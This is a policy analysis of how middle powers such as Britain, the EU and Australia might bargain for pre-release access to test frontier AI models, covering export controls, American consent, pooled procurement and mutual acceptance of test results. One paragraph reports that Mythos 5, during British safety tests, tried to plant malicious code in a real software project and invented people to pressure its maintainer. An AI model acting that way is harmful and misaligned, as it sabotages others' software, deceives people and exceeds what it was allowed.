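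The American export controls of June then made the talks harder. They required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). When the government lifted the controls at the end of the month, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). The British institute was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 in July (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

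Britain lost its privileged position on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times story cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic's first offer. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

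Two weeks later, Politico reported the White House request that American testers test models before foreign testers do. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

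### Expertise, law and American consent

A government might get access because its testers are good, because the law gives it power over developers, or because the developer's home government allows it. The table compares these explanations with what happened in 2026.

| Episode | Testers' expertise | Law where the testers are | American consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain tests Mythos Preview in April, but EU bodies don't | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't explain the difference |
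| Britain tests GPT-6 Astra before its release, around the start of September | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits if Washington had no objection |
| American testers see Mythos 5.1, but Britain and the EU don't | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| ENISA gets Mythos 5 by September | Unclear | May have helped | May have helped |

Expertise best explains what happened in April. The British institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, The Decoder reported, and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but in autumn 2025 it had not filled some leading positions. It also had rigid pay scales and slow hiring, while the British institute could pay above normal government rates.

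Expertise does not explain why American testers saw Mythos 5.1 in September when the British did not. The American government's testing office receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British institute was clearly still competent, since it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time.

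The EU got less access than Britain, although Britain had no power to compel testing. The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on the developers of powerful models, but mainly once they place a model on the European market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that Europe had been sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos there. EU guidelines narrow this gap a little by treating a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects people's rights there. Even so, developers tend to restrict the models that worry governments most, so the law may give the EU the least help in getting access to those models.

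The need for American consent fits the events of September much better. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it said that only American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to add foreign partners. But it gave no detailed reason for leaving out the British institute, and the White House request became public only three weeks later. The request also concerned the order of testing and was not a permanent ban.

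The most likely explanation is that the US government can decide whether foreigners see a sensitive model at all, and that developers then prefer testers who can tell them something useful. The evidence is a few episodes, mostly involving one company, but it suggests that middle powers would gain less from pooling their expertise than the British institute's early success implied, because they would still need American consent to test sensitive models.

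Foreign testers also need to show that they can contain the models. During the British institute's July tests, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic said the attack failed. The institute recorded 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour across ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. American officials could cite these cases as a reason to keep dangerous models at home, although American developers had similar accidents during their own tests.

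### What middle powers could offer together

Middle powers have more to bargain with than their testers. Brookings notes that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, memory chips and materials on which American technology companies depend. It recommends that middle powers combine their public purchasing through binding, reciprocal commitments, concentrating on systems such as hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care more about security and control than about the lowest price. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others had earlier called on countries to pool computing, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025).

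Advocates disagree about how hard middle powers should push. Brookings warns that using supplies as a weapon would provoke the confrontation these countries should avoid. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer better known for doubting middle-power plans, argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers should use their positions in the supply chain aggressively and negotiate together.

Neither proposal is mainly about safety testing. In safety testing, the governments' bargaining position depends on how much a developer gains from each additional tester. Once British experts have found a model's main flaws, a second institute's report probably adds less. That makes the institutes partial substitutes, so they could get better terms by bargaining jointly, but each would also be tempted to make its own deal. Britain had the most reason to make its own deal in April, when working alone got it a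 first look at Mythos, but since September it has had more reason to want allies.

Governments also have a free-riding problem. If British testers find a dangerous flaw and the developer repairs it, people in Japan and Kenya are safer too, even if their governments paid nothing. Britain therefore has reason to ask others to share the cost. But a country that wants to use a model to repair its own networks needs access to it, so it has a stronger motive to join a group that bargains for access than one that only shares test results.

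### Leicht's objections

A few days after the June export controls began, Leicht (2026) argued in *The Moonshot* that Washington had cut off its allies as a side effect of a domestic dispute, without seriously considering them. Foreign governments that tried to negotiate had wrongly assumed that the decision was about them. This is a serious problem for joint bargaining, since a coalition can't easily trade with officials who haven't noticed what it has to offer.

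He also expects the United States to draw members away one by one. He doubts that Britain would refuse if the United States offered it large investments in data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea are unlikely to join a coalition reliably, partly because they need American security guarantees. The most likely core would be the EU, Canada and Australia, with others joining later if relations with Washington got worse.

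That core would be much weaker in a negotiation over testing. It would lack Britain's testers and the chip industries of Japan and South Korea, though the EU would still have its market and chip-equipment makers. Leicht considers it very dangerous to include half-committed members who may later leave, so inviting everyone at the start wouldn't solve the problem. He proposes that members commit most of the money, staff and computing in advance, in a form they cannot take back if they defect.

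These objections concern a much larger project than joint testing. Leicht was considering whether middle powers could build their own frontier model, at a cost of perhaps $500 billion over four years. A testing coalition would cost far less and would not create a rival to American developers, so Washington would have less reason to break it up. But Washington could still break it up easily by giving the British institute early access, which might be worth more to Britain than anything its partners could offer.

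Washington may also discourage countries from joining. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains whose signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, the draft told recipients they could not combine the agreement with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was apparently a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

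Leicht's main alternative is for governments to sign long-term agreements with American developers, covering both government use of AI and the terms for domestic companies. He says a supplier might raise prices, reduce the supply when computing power is scarce, or cut a country off completely. Governments can guard against higher prices by making it easy to switch developers, and against shortages by using data centres in several countries. A cut-off is the hardest to prepare for, and for that he suggests keeping some secure computing at home and a weaker allied developer, such as Mistral, in reserve.

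A government could ask for pre-release testing in the same agreement. It would then negotiate as a large customer as well as a regulator, and customers who can switch suppliers have often got good terms. But a contract with Anthropic would not bind the White House, and the events of September suggest that American consent matters more than Anthropic's willingness.

### What pooled drug purchases suggest

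Governments have more experience of joint bargaining over medicines. *Pooled procurement of drugs in low and middle income countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2021) compared drug prices in seven countries that bought them in different ways. It found that central buying by the public sector led to much lower prices, but the savings were smaller when a few sellers controlled the supply.

The second finding is discouraging for governments that want access to frontier models, because very few companies make them. If governments pool their purchases of a drug that many factories produce, they can move a large order to the cheapest supplier. In April, no other developer was offering a model with the same abilities as Mythos, so governments could not have moved an order for it elsewhere. Pooling should become more useful as more developers catch up.

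The study measured centralised public buying, which is easier to organise than a common position among independent governments. Belgium and the Netherlands have tried negotiating jointly for expensive patented drugs. Their talks over Orkambi, a treatment for cystic fibrosis, failed in 2017, and the Dutch government later made its own deal with the manufacturer. In 2018 the two countries jointly agreed terms for Spinraza, which treats a rare muscle disease. Because the prices are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether either country would have paid more alone, but the Orkambi case shows how easily a member can make a separate deal.

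Money also matters less in testing than in medicine. Governments usually want access, time and technical help from developers, while a drug company wants to be paid for every dose. A developer may even benefit from a report from a good tester. So while drug buyers mostly have to win a larger share of a fixed sum, a testing coalition could offer to make testing less of a burden.

### Making one country's tests count in others

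Chemical companies already have such an arrangement. In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's methods and quality rules when it tests a chemical, the other members must accept the data when they assess the chemical's safety. National inspectors check that laboratories follow the rules. Some countries outside the OECD also take part.

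Each government still makes its own decision about the chemical. For example, Germany must accept properly produced Japanese data on whether a pesticide harms fish, but it can still ban a pesticide that Japan allows. Governments can therefore join without giving up much control, and companies don't have to repeat the same test for every country. The OECD, which runs the system, has estimated that it saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year. That estimate isn't independent, but avoiding repeat tests clearly saves money.

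An AI version would let a group of governments offer developers something none of them could offer alone. Suppose a developer faced separate evaluations in Britain, the EU, Australia and Japan. The four could agree to accept one set of results if the developer gave the testers access well before release. The developer would save time, and each government would see the evidence earlier. Even Britain would gain, because its institute's work would count in three other markets.

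The network's exercises show how much work this would take. Chemical laboratories follow detailed methods that governments have agreed on over decades. In the Vancouver exercise, automatic graders disagreed with human graders about a quarter of the time, and results could depend on the settings. Its best-practice document is an early step towards common methods, but the network's members don't have to accept tests that follow it. Developers also often change their models and safeguards, while a chemical stays the same after testing.

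A bigger difficulty is that AI developers face few compulsory tests. Chemical companies value mutual acceptance because governments will not let them sell many products without test data. Only the EU has a binding evaluation duty for AI, so a developer that wants to avoid four tests can usually refuse some of them. Mutual acceptance will be more useful to developers if more countries make testing compulsory, so laws that look like an alternative to cooperation could make cooperation easier.

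Other governments could also agree to rely on American test results for the most sensitive models. That would suit the White House, which wants its own testers to go first. But those governments would depend on an office with far less money than Britain's, and on a government that might not share everything it found. A better arrangement for them would let American testers go first but guarantee foreign institutes access before release.

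### The Paris Call, the Manchester Compact and Australia's plans

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France hosted about 50 people from governments, companies and research for a meeting on AI safety. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments, developers and researchers agreed to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, building on the network's work, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.

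The repository could make models easier to compare than the network's third exercise did, because that exercise left out the models' names. Governments could also use it as a basis for accepting one another's test results, though the published commitments don't oblige them to accept those results. A developer could keep its promise to allow independent testing by choosing its own experts, without including a foreign government's institute.

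The list of signatories limits what the Call can achieve as a bargain. BetaKit names the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the first to endorse it. Britain, which has the strongest testers outside the United States, sent government representatives but is on neither list, so it apparently did not sign. The American treasury secretary attended, but the United States did not join, nor did Google or Meta.

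Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His criticism seems right about access. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, but the commitments would not let a signatory's testers see the next Mythos model if the US government objected.

Britain is pursuing a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for the public good, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The British institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting,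 in Miami.

Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This may be the most useful part of the plan for governments with few testers, because they could get a competent evaluation without building their own institute. It would also help Britain, because if several governments relied on its institute, a developer that refused to work with the British would disappoint all of them.

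But the G20 includes the United States and China and normally works by consensus, so the compact faces the same obstacle as the network. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A smaller group could act sooner by agreeing to accept the British institute's results, and could invite others later.

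As of early December 2026, no group of governments appears to have agreed to negotiate together for pre-release access. Australia has chosen to legislate instead. If its planned duty to allow independent evaluation applies only to models sold in Australia, developers could avoid it by not selling a model there, much as the restricted launch of Mythos kept it largely outside EU law. The Australian market alone may be too small to deter them. But if Australia accepted British or EU test results as proof of compliance, developers would have less reason to stay away, and testers in all three places would have a stronger claim to early access.
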